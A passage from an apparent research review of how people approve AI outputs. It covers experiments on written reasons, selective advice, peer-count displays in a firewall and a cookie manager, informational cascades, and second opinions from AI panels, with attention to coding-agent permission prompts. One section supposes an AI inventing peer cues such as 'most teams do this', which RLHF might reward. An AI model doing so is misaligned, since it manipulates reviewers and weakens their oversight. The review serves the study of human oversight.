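One possible remedy is to make people explain their decisions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested this in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) with students in a data science course at a US university. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four of the suggestions contained planted flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an illogical reading of possible results, and the other four were sound. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and a randomly chosen half also had to write a brief reason each time.

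The students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. They also accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, but that difference could be due to chance. If we count the flawed suggestions as the harmful outputs, d' was about 1.3 for the students who gave reasons and about 0.5 for the others. If writing reasons had only made students more reluctant to accept, they would have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that changing how people approve AI outputs can improve their judgement.

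Students often gave weak reasons. Those who accepted a flawed suggestion most often wrote something like "it's reasonable" or "worth adding", and some defended the invented references by saying that extra evidence is always good. Some students rejected every flawed suggestion and gave "Not really necessary" as the reason. Requiring reasons may have helped partly by slowing students down. Excluding those who accepted everything, students who had to give reasons took a median of 297 seconds over the eight decisions, compared with 121 seconds for students who did not have to. The requirement may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad.

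Tao and colleagues required a reason for rejections as well as acceptances. Requiring reasons only for acceptances would make rejection easier and might lead people to reject good outputs to save effort. Half of the suggestions in the study were flawed, far more than one would expect among a coding agent's commands, and eight decisions are too few for people to tire of the procedure. Written reasons would probably suit plans, which users see less often, better than individual permission prompts, because someone who answers hundreds of prompts a week would soon paste the same reason each time.

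### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

An AI can also save people effort by giving advice less often. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group every time. The other group learned that it would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and on two of the first six decisions it displayed "No advice available". The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

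Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 53% with the selective AI and 38% with the one that always advised. Among everyone else, it was 68% and 73%, not a statistically significant difference. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the contrast to mental effort. In their view, people who trust their own judgement find it tiring to keep weighing it against someone else's, so they benefit from a break, while less confident people lose help they wanted. The study did not test whether the people who rated their skills highest actually knew more about finance.

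The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting it could never be a false approval. Many participants had already chosen one of the two good options in a scenario, so switching to the other gained them nothing. An exploratory analysis suggests that the self-perceived experts made somewhat better decisions with the selective AI, but the experiment can't show whether they would also have accepted bad advice more readily. The slightly higher approval of overreach in Yan's screening group gives some reason to worry that they would.

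The AI also withheld its advice at random, regardless of what participants believed. This isolates the effect of a reputation for being selective, but it doesn't test the main reason for building such a system, which is to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. On two decisions, the comparison group's constant adviser also recommended the other good option regardless of what the person had chosen. This may have irritated self-perceived experts, which would explain some of the 15-point gap.

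### Peer cues that the AI writes itself

An AI can include a peer cue in its own output, for instance by telling a developer that "most teams do this". The developer usually can't tell whether the claim is based on any count. None of the experiments above tested such a claim, but people trusted a baseless "I am sure", and they could plausibly trust a baseless claim about other teams too, while also feeling some pressure to conform. If raters preferred answers with such claims, RLHF would reward a model for making them whether or not they were true.

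Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to change people's beliefs through evidence, sound argument, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and says Claude should express no more confidence than it has. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec said its models should not manipulate users or conceal relevant facts to steer them towards the models' own agenda, and should express uncertainty where it matters. Both documents describe intended behaviour and are not evidence of how the models behave in practice.

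Both sets of rules would prohibit an invented claim about what most teams do, but they might allow a true one, even where approval is so common that the claim gives the reviewer almost no reason to approve.

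## A firewall and a cookie manager that showed other users' choices

In the 2000s, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built two programs that asked people to allow or block something and showed them how many other users had chosen each option. Acumen managed cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise and track visitors. Bonfire was a personal firewall, which controls which software on a computer may use the internet. A permission prompt with a peer cue would be similar, but would ask about an agent's command instead of a website or a piece of software. The counts in Acumen and Bonfire were real, unlike a claim about what most teams do that an AI has invented.

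### What the two programs displayed

*Supporting Privacy Management via Community Experience and Expertise* (Goecks and Mynatt, 2005) describes Acumen, a browser toolbar that listed every website using cookies on the current page, with a coloured circle beside each name. The outer ring was green if at least 90% of users allowed the site's cookies, yellow if 75% to 90% did, and red if fewer did. The centre used the same colours for a smaller group of "experts". Clicking on a site's name showed the exact numbers. Goecks and Mynatt set the thresholds high so that a few people blocking a site would be enough to change its colour.

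Acumen allowed all cookies unless the user objected. The number of people who "allowed" a site therefore included every visitor who had never thought about it. Some blocks were also automatic, because each new account came with two rules that blocked a site once 20% of all users or 10% of the experts were blocking it. Automatic blocks counted towards these percentages, so one user's rule could trigger another's. On average, people in the trial blocked ten sites themselves and seven by rule.

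To choose the experts, Acumen counted how often a user had explicitly allowed or blocked each site, took the square root of each count and added up the results. Four decisions about one site therefore earned 2 points, while one decision about each of four sites earned 4. The top 20% of scorers became experts. This score measures how active users are, not how often they are right, so someone who blocked many harmless sites could have become an expert.

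*Challenges in Supporting End-User Privacy and Security Management with Social Navigation* (Goecks, Edwards and Mynatt, 2009) describes a firewall, Bonfire, and a cookie manager, Acumen. Bonfire opened an alert window whenever a program tried to use the internet. The window showed the most popular decision, with a coloured circle that matched one of the buttons the user could press. Below that, it showed how many users had made each decision and the most popular tags, short labels that users could attach to a program to describe it or explain why they had blocked it. A separate window listed the user's past decisions, in green if they agreed with the majority and in red if they didn't. Goecks and colleagues intended the red to help users find decisions worth a second look, but it may also have put some normative pressure on them.

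Goecks and colleagues added the tags because people using Acumen had followed the count without knowing the reasons for it. They argue that counts are easier to interpret for books or recipes, because people choose those knowing what they like. People who allow a program through a firewall may have no idea what it does, and the count doesn't show how many of them knew. The next user might at least learn from a tag that someone had recognised the program as spyware. Goecks and colleagues collected feedback on seven rounds of prototypes, but they don't report testing whether the tags reduced copying.

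### Nine users for six weeks

Goecks and Mynatt gave Acumen to nine people for six weeks. Seven were graduate students and two were office workers outside the technology industry. Only two had managed their cookies before. In interviews, six of the nine said they had blocked a site solely or largely because of what other users had done. Three doubted that the experts knew more than anyone else, so they used the figures for all users instead. These doubts were reasonable, since the trial had only two experts.

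Nine users can show that this kind of copying happens, but not how common it is. Even if they had been a random sample, six out of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 93%. No group used the toolbar without the counts, so we also can't tell how many of these sites people would have blocked anyway.

The trial is decent evidence that users seldom blocked good sites, but poor evidence that they blocked most of the bad ones. Goecks and Mynatt used information from privacy groups to classify the 85 sites that at least one person had blocked, and judged 72 undesirable, 3 desirable and 10 somewhere in between. They also classified the 85 most popular sites that nobody had blocked and found 11 undesirable. From this they calculate that users blocked 87% of undesirable sites (72 of 83). But the calculation combines all the blocked sites with a small sample of the unblocked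 ones, since the nine users had visited more than 2,650 sites. If the other unblocked sites were like the 85 popular ones, users blocked less than 20% of undesirable sites and let more than 300 through.

In the interviews, users also described responding to the counts in different ways, which an average effect on approval would hide. One felt that agreement from others was "a pat on the back". Another thought more carefully whenever she was about to disagree with the majority. A third began managing cookies because other people were doing it, regardless of which sites they blocked.

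The experts made more of their blocks by hand and fewer by rule than the others did. Acumen selected its experts by counting the decisions they made by hand, so this difference doesn't show that expertise makes people more independent.

### How a cascade forms

Goecks and colleagues explain the copying as an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that such runs of copying can form even if everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

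Suppose a command is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and users decide one after another whether to allow it. Each user has private evidence, such as from a quick look at the code, that is correct two times in three. Each also sees what everyone before them decided, but not why.

Ann decides first and follows her own evidence, so everyone after her can work out what it was. If Bob's evidence agrees with her decision, he makes the same one. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob both allow the command. Carol, who is next, knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was too. Together they outweigh any contrary evidence of her own, so she allows the command whatever she has seen. Nobody can infer her evidence from her decision, so Dan and everyone after him are in the same position she was in. If Ann and Bob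 had disagreed, their evidence would have cancelled out and Carol would have decided as if she were first.

| Decisions of the first two users | Probability if the command is safe | Probability if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both allow it | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| Both block it | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| They disagree | 2/9 | 2/9 |

If the command is safe, Ann allows it with probability 2/3. Bob then allows it if his evidence is right (2/3), or if his evidence is wrong and the coin lands on "allow" (1/6), for a total probability of 5/6. Multiplying 2/3 by 5/6 gives 5/9, the probability of a correct cascade after two users. A wrong cascade has probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the process starts again with the next two users. A cascade eventually forms, and the probability that it is wrong is 2/9 divided by 7/9, or about 29%.

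A person deciding alone would be wrong 33% of the time. Seeing earlier decisions, however many, reduces that rate by less than five percentage points. If users could see each other's evidence instead, errors would become very rare as the evidence accumulated.

The table also shows that a large number of approvals may be weak evidence of safety. Two approvals are 2.5 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one. If 998 more people then approve, the ratio is still 2.5, because they would have approved whether the command was safe or dangerous. If ten people decided without seeing each other's choices and all approved, the ratio would be 2^10, or 1,024. In this model, 1,000 approvals and no refusals should even make us suspect that the users did not decide independently, because misleading evidence would have led about 333 of 1,000 independent users to block a safe command.

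Cascades also concentrate errors on fewer commands. When users decide alone, about a third of them get each command wrong, so many people object to a dangerous one. In a cascade, users judge most commands correctly, but nearly all of them make the same mistake on 29% of commands. The average error rate is slightly lower, but a dangerous command is more likely to get through without anyone objecting.

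### How far the 29% can be trusted

The 29% figure assumes that people flip a coin when the evidence is tied. If they followed their own evidence instead, the probability of a wrong cascade would fall to 20%, because Bob's decision would then reveal what he had seen. Similarly, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the theory, point out that overconfident people rely more on their own evidence, so everyone after them learns from it.

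Slightly better information at the start can have the opposite effect. If the others know that Ann is even a little better informed than they are, Bob follows her regardless of what he has seen himself, and so does everyone after him. Everyone then relies on Ann's evidence alone, which is wrong almost a third of the time. Acumen's display of expert choices could have had this effect if users had trusted the experts and the experts had decided first.

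The model also assumes that half of all commands are dangerous. In the invented example at the start of the report, only 20 outputs in 1,000 were harmful, so the odds that an output was harmless were 49 to 1. Contrary evidence that is right two times in three lowers those odds only to about 25 to 1. A user who minded both kinds of error equally would therefore approve regardless of her evidence, even if she were the first to decide, and a count of such users' approvals would give later users no information about the output. Her evidence would affect her decision only if she thought approving a harmful output was more than about 25 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one.

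In theory, a cascade is easy to break because so little evidence supports it. If someone publishes one new piece of evidence against the command that is as reliable as each user's own, the users after Carol will start paying attention to what they see themselves. So one credible report of damage could outweigh a long list of approvals.

### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with sequences of six people, whose private evidence was right two times in three. *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues) reanalyses 45 of these sequences. In 64% of them, a cascade formed and lasted to the end, and in 27% at least one formed and then broke. People whose own evidence contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, which perfect reasoners in the model never do. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001)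 replicated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming, and also found substantial cascades.

A sequence of six decisions is too short to show whether cascades last. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people, mostly students at two Californian universities. A computer screen showed an urn of nine balls, with either red or blue in the majority. Each person saw all the earlier guesses and the colour of one ball, then guessed the majority colour. A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one ten cents.

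A cascade formed and lasted to the end in only 25 of the 322 sequences. People who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it 84% of the time, so their guesses gave later players useful information. Most broken cascades formed again on the same answer, but wrong ones switched to the right answer more than 21% of the time, while right ones switched to the wrong answer less than 6% of the time. Later cascades were therefore more often correct than early ones.

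These results suggest that 1,000 approvals are usually stronger evidence than the first two. They also allow a better estimate of the error rate. In the experiment, about 85% of people facing a tie followed their own evidence instead of choosing at random. With that figure, the formula gives a wrong cascade about 23% of the time when each person's evidence is right two times in three, before accounting for cascades that correct themselves.

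But the players in this experiment saw every guess in order, so they noticed when someone broke a run. Users who see only totals can't tell when that happens. If the 400th user blocks a command because she has found something wrong with it, the next user sees "399 allowed, 1 blocked". The players also knew exactly how reliable everyone's evidence was, and nobody guessed by reflex. Users of Acumen or a coding agent know much less about the people they are copying.

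Cascades can also occur among experienced professionals. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 survey describes experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices over their own evidence. It also cites research on patients who refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. A visible count of refusals could produce false rejections of AI outputs in the same way, although most of the worry about AI approval concerns false approvals.

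### Larger tests of displayed choices

Later experiments tested displays like Acumen's with more people. Besmer, Watson and Lipford (2010) showed people what others had chosen for a set of privacy settings. The information changed their choices only when the display made it prominent enough. A small line of text under a permission prompt might therefore have much less effect than a large red circle showing the same numbers.

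Patil and colleagues (2011) simulated the installation of social network and messaging software, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. Some participants saw which privacy settings most of their contacts preferred. This influenced their choices, but less than the setting's sensitivity did. Participants who had an opinion about a feature seem to have relied mainly on that opinion. Developers who can't tell what a command does have less basis for an opinion, so a count of other users' choices might affect them more.

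For his doctoral thesis, *Understanding the social navigation user experience*, Goecks (2009) ran an experiment on online donations to charity. He predicted that people would treat others' choices as information but give them less weight than their own views, and that larger and more unanimous groups would have more influence. The results supported most of his predictions and were mixed on the rest.

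None of these three experiments can show whether the counts made decisions more accurate, because privacy preferences and donations have no agreed correct answer. An experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) avoids part of this problem. On a news-sharing site where users vote comments up or down, the researchers gave some new comments an artificial up-vote, gave others an artificial down-vote, and left the rest alone. They chose the comments at random, so the added vote contained no information about quality, and any effect on later votes came from the cue alone.

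Comments that started with an artificial up-vote attracted more up-votes and ended with higher scores. When a comment started with an artificial down-vote, later users tended to vote it up, which largely cancelled the effect. If reviewers of AI outputs behaved the same way, a careless early approval would lead to more approvals, while later reviewers would soon cancel out a careless early refusal. That would be bad for safety, because they might cancel out a well-founded early refusal too.

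It is doubtful that the asymmetry carries over to AI approvals. Voting up a comment is friendly and has no downside for the voter, and correcting an unfair down-vote can feel like defending someone, a motive that doesn't apply to a shell command. The kidney patients copied refusals and Acumen's users copied blocks, perhaps because refusing seemed safer. Refusing is usually more trouble for a developer with a deadline, so developers seem more likely to copy approvals. None of these experiments put a peer count in an AI approval prompt, so the direction of the effect remains a guess.

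### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to hide the count until the user has decided. Goecks and colleagues propose letting the user make a first choice, see what others did and then change her mind if she wants. Only the first choice is counted, so the count does not influence the decisions it includes. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment supports the idea, because people conformed much less after writing down their own judgement.

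But this adds a step to every prompt, and users could click anything the first time and think only the second time. Goecks and colleagues suggest rewarding correct first answers, but someone would have to work out what those are. A worse problem for coding agents is that users who approve by reflex would also do so at the first step.

A designer could also collect decisions for a while before showing any. This gives the first users no help, and new malicious software often does most of its damage early. Another proposal from Goecks and colleagues is a button labelled "go with the community decision", which leaves the count unchanged because the person who presses it adds no new evidence. This only works if people who copy the majority use the button. The program also needs a policy for when the majority later changes its mind. A firewall can ask the user again or reverse her choice, but reversing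 approval of a command doesn't help if the command has already deleted a directory.

A bare count also doesn't show what anyone knew, and showing people's reasons addresses this weakness. Goecks and colleagues think that the more people can express, the less others will copy blindly. Free text lets people express the most, but it takes effort to write and is hard to summarise. Bonfire used tags because they are quicker. But it displayed the number of users beside each tag, so people could copy the tags as easily as the decisions.

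Reading other people's reasons may not improve judgement by itself, just as longer AI explanations did not in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Reasons probably help most when they are specific enough to check. The next user can look for evidence that a program "contacts an unknown server", but "seems fine" only shows that someone else approved.

A program could instead give more weight to users who have been right before. It would then have to record each person's decisions, which is awkward in a privacy tool, and it would need a long history before the weights were useful. Acumen's expert score rewarded activity, which avoided the need to determine who was right, but three of Acumen's nine users didn't believe in the score.

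Groups that decide in a known order can protect less senior members from the influence of the others by having them go first. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar. A software team could have its junior reviewers comment on a plan first. Such an order is impractical for permission prompts, because users around the world answer whenever their agents ask.

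Finally, a designer can keep the count but include only independent decisions, leaving out defaults, automatic rules and choices that people made after seeing the total. Even that may not be enough for AI outputs. If a thousand users read the same agent's description of a command and none of them open the script, they are relying on one piece of evidence, and an error in it will mislead all of them.

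A restricted count will also be small. Even without restrictions, only about a quarter of the sites in Acumen's database had been visited by two or more of its nine users. A larger user base would help with popular sites and standard commands. But agents often write commands for one particular project, and for most of those there would be no other users' choices to count.

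## AI advice shown with a second opinion

A colleague or another AI can give a second opinion on a command even when there are no other users' choices to count. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on whether such opinions help people decide when to follow an AI. The AI in these experiments was a small text classifier that gave a verdict without reasons. Later studies have used panels of AIs that give reasons.

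### A peer's answer beside the AI's

Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The AI was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, a control group saw only the AI's verdict. Three other groups also saw another worker's answer, which that worker had given without seeing the AI's verdict. Lu and colleagues chose these peers so that they agreed with the AI 77%, 51% or 30% of the time.

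The peer's answer reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups. With the peers who agreed most often, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. The table's second and third columns follow from the agreement rates, and the last two give each change as Cohen's d, the difference from the control group in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small.

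| Peer's agreement with the AI | Peer was right | AI was right when the peer disagreed | Over-reliance (d) | Under-reliance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 57% | −0.26 | +0.14 |
| 51% | 52% | 73% | −0.31 | +0.17 |
| 30% | 42% | 74% | −0.44 | +0.22 |

Accuracy did not change significantly in any group, and the third column suggests why. Even when the peer disagreed, the AI was more likely to be right than wrong, so a participant with no view about the review should have stayed with the AI. But when one of the 77% peers disagreed, the odds that a participant followed the AI fell by about 70% if the AI was right and 68% if it was wrong. Participants became more willing to reject the AI's verdict but no better at spotting its mistakes. In signal detection terms, their threshold for rejecting the AI fell while their sensitivity stayed about the same.

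The peers who agreed with the AI least were less accurate than chance, but they reduced over-reliance the most because they contradicted the AI on 14 of the 20 reviews. People who saw a peer agree with the AI followed it no more often than people who saw no peer. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants used the overall level of disagreement as a rough measure of the AI's accuracy rather than trying to work out who was right about each review.

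With changes of 12 and 6 points, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the AI errs on more than about a third of items. If the same changes applied to the invented reviewer who sees 20 harmful outputs in 1,000, a second opinion would prevent two or three false approvals and cause about 60 false rejections. It would reduce total harm only if a false approval did more than about 25 times as much harm as a false rejection.

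Participants took slightly longer to decide when they saw peers who agreed 51% or 30% of the time (d = 0.17 and 0.15), but not when they saw peers who agreed 77% of the time. Those who saw peers who agreed 30% of the time were also more confident in their correct answers than the control group. This effect looks large (d = 1.08), but it was calculated from averages for each review, which vary much less than individual ratings. Confidence in wrong answers did not differ significantly between any two groups.

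Each review was 280 to 300 words long and would take about a minute to read, but the median participant finished the whole experiment in less than three minutes. Most participants must have skimmed the reviews, so they had little besides the two verdicts to base their decisions on. A second opinion would probably matter less to someone who had studied the item. Lu and colleagues point out that people who label data for a living often work just as fast.

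### Calling the peer an AI

In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues showed the same peer answers but told some participants that the answers came from another AI model. The label had no significant effect on over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. People who saw a second opinion rejected more correct AI verdicts than the control group, whichever label they saw. Accuracy was significantly lower than in the control group in two of the four groups that saw a second opinion.

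The label probably made little difference because it gave people almost no information. They had no reason to want the approval of an anonymous worker, and they did not know how accurate either source was. They could see only whether the two verdicts agreed. A second opinion from a respected colleague might well have more influence. The result also doesn't show that a second AI is as useful as a second person, because a real second AI would disagree with the first on different reviews than a person would.

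### Second opinions on request

In the third experiment, with 336 people, participants outside the control group had to press a button to see the peer's answer, and only about a third ever did. Under-reliance still rose across everyone who had the button (d = 0.12 with peers who often agreed with the AI and 0.16 with peers who seldom did). Over-reliance and accuracy did not change significantly, and, unlike before, people did not take longer to decide.

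Lu and colleagues matched 31 people who had used the button to ask for the opinions of high-agreement peers with control participants of similar age, education and background. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Accuracy was 73% among those who asked and 69% among their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 people who asked for the opinions of low-agreement peers, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

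Lu and colleagues suggest that asking for a second opinion helps because people ask more often when the AI is wrong, but the evidence is weak. People who used the button with high-agreement peers did so for 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. That 4-point difference can hardly explain a 14-point fall in over-reliance. People who ask may also be more careful than the people they were matched with, in ways that a questionnaire doesn't capture.

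If under-reliance rose in the whole group but not among those who asked for a second opinion, it must have risen among people who never saw one. The button may have made people suspect that the AI was unreliable, or 31 pairs may have been too few to detect a rise among those who asked. Letting people ask is a sensible idea, but this exploratory analysis doesn't establish that it works.

### Panels of three and five AIs

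Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, replaced the single peer with more AIs. For their main study, they recruited 260 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. Participants made a first guess, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then decided. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions, and each was correct on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. A language model put the reasons for each tree's advice into words.

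People's first guesses were right 64% of the time. On the income task, their final accuracy averaged 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median final accuracy was 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. These gains are equivalent to one to two more correct answers in 50. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Each group had only about 30 people, so five AIs may still have helped a little.

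Whether the AIs agreed with each other mattered much more than how many there were. The next table covers only cases in which the majority answer of a three-AI panel differed from the person's first guess.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority, 3–0 | Switched to a correct majority, 2–1 | Switched to a wrong majority, 3–0 | Switched to a wrong majority, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
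| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Unanimity made people much more likely to switch, whether the panel was right or wrong. Once they had disagreed with a panel, they were hardly better than chance at telling whether it was right. Following unanimous panels still improved accuracy on reoffending and dating, because those panels were usually right. This is an advantage over a fixed notice such as "most of your colleagues approve these", since unanimity varies from case to case and contains some information about each one. (The figures for wrong unanimous panels are the least reliable, because such panels were rare.)

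### One dissenting AI

People switched less often when one of the five AIs dissented than when all five agreed. The rate fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The drop on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. With a 3–2 split, people switched in less than a third of cases on every task. Confidence rose after unanimous advice, barely changed after a 4–1 split, and fell after a 3–2 split on income and reoffending.

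Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenter reduces the pressure to conform, and they recommend showing minority views. But people who conform less can also make worse decisions. When people predicted reoffending and their first guess differed from the majority's answer, their final decision was right 67% of the time with a unanimous panel and 37% with one dissenter. With a dissenter, they were only half as likely to switch to the majority's answer when it was right.

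A dissenter appeared whenever one of the models happened to give a different answer, whereas Asch planted the dissenters in his line experiments. The 5–0 and 4–1 panels were therefore shown with different cases, and some of the contrast between them may come from the cases. To isolate the dissenter's effect, an experiment would need to show the same case with and without one.

Making the AIs seem human had little effect on decisions. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited another 88 people and gave them three AIs with photographs, names and a conversational tone. Switching rates were 63% on income, 41% on reoffending and 52% on dating, compared with 64%, 40% and 45% for the plain panels. Neither these differences nor those in accuracy were significant. People found the human-like panel more useful on dating (4.2 compared with 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 6) and felt more in charge of their decisions on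 income. These participants were recruited separately from those who saw the plain panels, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

### Advisers who make the same mistakes

Agreement between advisers is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Suppose several AIs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. The table shows how likely they are to be right when they all agree, first if their errors are independent, then if they all repeat one shared answer half the time, perhaps because they learned it from the same data.

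| AIs that all agree | Right, with independent errors | Right, with a shared answer in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% |

If three AIs make independent errors, the chance that all are right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance that all are wrong is 0.3³, or 0.027. When they agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.343/0.370, or 93%. If they repeat a shared answer half the time, the two chances become 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343 = 0.522 and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.164, and the probability that they are right when they agree falls to 76%. In the last column, agreement among five AIs is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three, because five AIs that agree are more likely to be repeating a shared answer. Long runs of approvals in an informational cascade are weak evidence for a similar reason.

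Shared errors are likely in practice. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that anyone can set up many agents on the same data, and that the number of agents is then unrelated to their accuracy. People can share an AI's errors too. In the film-review experiment, the peers who agreed with the AI most often were wrong about 18% of the reviews it got right and 60% of those it got wrong. When one of these peers agreed with the AI, the AI was right 80% of the time. It would have been right 88% of the time if the peer had been equally accurate but made independent errors. Lu and colleagues chose these peers because they agreed with the AI, which exaggerates the overlap in errors, but some reviews probably mislead almost everyone.

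Shared errors also weaken one of Tsuchiya and Baba's arguments. They reason that five AIs should have helped more than three if people had simply used the panel as a vote, so they take the lack of further gain as a sign of social conformity. But their AIs all came from the same set of 500 training cases. If AIs shared answers as often as in the table, a majority of three would be right 74% of the time and a majority of five 77%. A study with groups of 30 people could easily fail to detect a difference that small, even if everyone followed the majority.

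For someone approving an agent's work, two reviews by the same model under different names may therefore be worth little more than one. A second reviewer that is less accurate but makes different mistakes could be more useful.

### Information or pressure?

A panel of AIs could exert informational influence, normative influence or both. Tsuchiya and Baba tested for both by asking participants how intelligent the AIs seemed and how much pressure they felt from them. Average pressure ratings were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a 0–6 scale. In the main study, people who felt more pressure switched significantly more in one of the nine groups, and people who thought the AI more intelligent switched significantly more in two. About one of the 18 correlations tested would be significant by chance, so this is weak evidence for either kind of influence. In their comments, some participants said that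 the majority seemed more likely to be correct, and others said they felt they had to go along with it.

Song and colleagues found clearer signs of pressure. In their experiment, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, which presented the same arguments regardless of their number. When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents moved the person's opinion 0.51 points towards their own on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved it 0.16 points away. The effect of five agents did not differ significantly from that of one. When the agents agreed with a participant, five made the person's view more extreme than three did.

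Participants with five agents reported more normative influence than those with one, but no more informational influence. One participant compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". A host agent encouraged this feeling by pointing out that the other agents all agreed. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the other groups, and within it younger people tended to report more pressure. Song and colleagues think five agents persuaded less than three because people resented being pushed, but they did not measure resentment.

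The two studies can be reconciled because the extra sources added information in only one of them. The extra agents only divided up the same arguments, so people were right not to treat them as more informative. Each extra decision tree, however, gave its own verdict on a question with a correct answer. Approving an AI's output is closer to the decision-tree case, though less so with a panel of agents built on one model.

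The two kinds of influence call for different remedies. If people follow a panel of AIs because they think its members are independent experts, telling them that the AIs share a model or training data should help. If they follow it because they feel outnumbered, that warning may do little, and having them decide before they see the panel's view would probably work better.

### AI advisers compared with human ones

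Unlike in the film-review experiment, the label made a difference when Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022) showed people an AI's answer and a human's at the same time, as reported in *Social influences in the digital era*. In their first study, 156 people had seven seconds to estimate how many white dots were on a screen. They then saw two estimates, one 15% too high and the other 15% too low. The AI gave the high estimate for half of the participants, and the human gave it for the rest. On average, people's own estimates ended up 26% away from the AI's and 31% away from the human's (d = 0.20).

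When the same people later estimated the dots again without advice, their answers were 35 dots higher than their first attempts if the AI had guessed high, and 16 higher if it had guessed low. This lasting influence suggests that people believed the AI. Of the 156 participants, 121 also said that the AI was more accurate than the human, although the two were always equally wrong.

In the second study, Riva and colleagues showed 102 people evocative pictures, each with two descriptions randomly labelled "AI" and "human", and asked them to rate which description fitted better. Ratings leaned towards the description labelled "human" by about a quarter of a point from the middle of an 11-point scale (d = 0.23). People seem to expect AIs to be good at counting and humans to be good at finding meaning.

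Showing both sources together encourages people to compare them. In the film-review experiment, each participant saw only one label on the second opinion. The task, judging a review's tone, falls between counting and interpretation. Riva and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people conformed to robots on a subjective task when there was no human alternative. The moral-dilemma experiment by Venerina and colleagues also showed each group only one kind of adviser, and an AI that gave reasons had about as much measured influence as six people.

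A code change shown with an AI's review and a colleague's review side by side would be closer to the design that Riva and colleagues used. If developers see finding bugs as a task for machines, they may favour the AI's verdict when the two reviews conflict. But they might decide differently if they know the colleague and have to keep working with them. The volunteers and crowd workers in these experiments judged dots, films and strangers' incomes, and none had to explain a decision to the person they had overruled.

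## Being told that colleagues rely on AI

A reviewer who has no second opinion on an AI's output may still know that most of her colleagues rely on that AI. This peer cue is the same for every output, so it can't help her tell good outputs from bad ones. But she may infer from it that the AI is reliable, or expect less blame if she accepts a bad output.

### Popularity compared with accuracy

In *Why trust an algorithm?*, Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018) had people solve timed mazes for money. Participants could pay for an algorithm's help, which they knew was imperfect. Information about how many others had used the algorithm had more effect on whether they paid than information about its accuracy.

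People who adopted the algorithm without any information about it paid less attention and did worse at the mazes. Those who adopted it after learning about other people's use were more engaged and performed better. This favours telling people about others' use, but participants chose whether to adopt the algorithm, so the information may have changed who used it as well as how they used it. Better maze performance also doesn't show that anyone became better at spotting bad help.

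### When using an algorithm is normal

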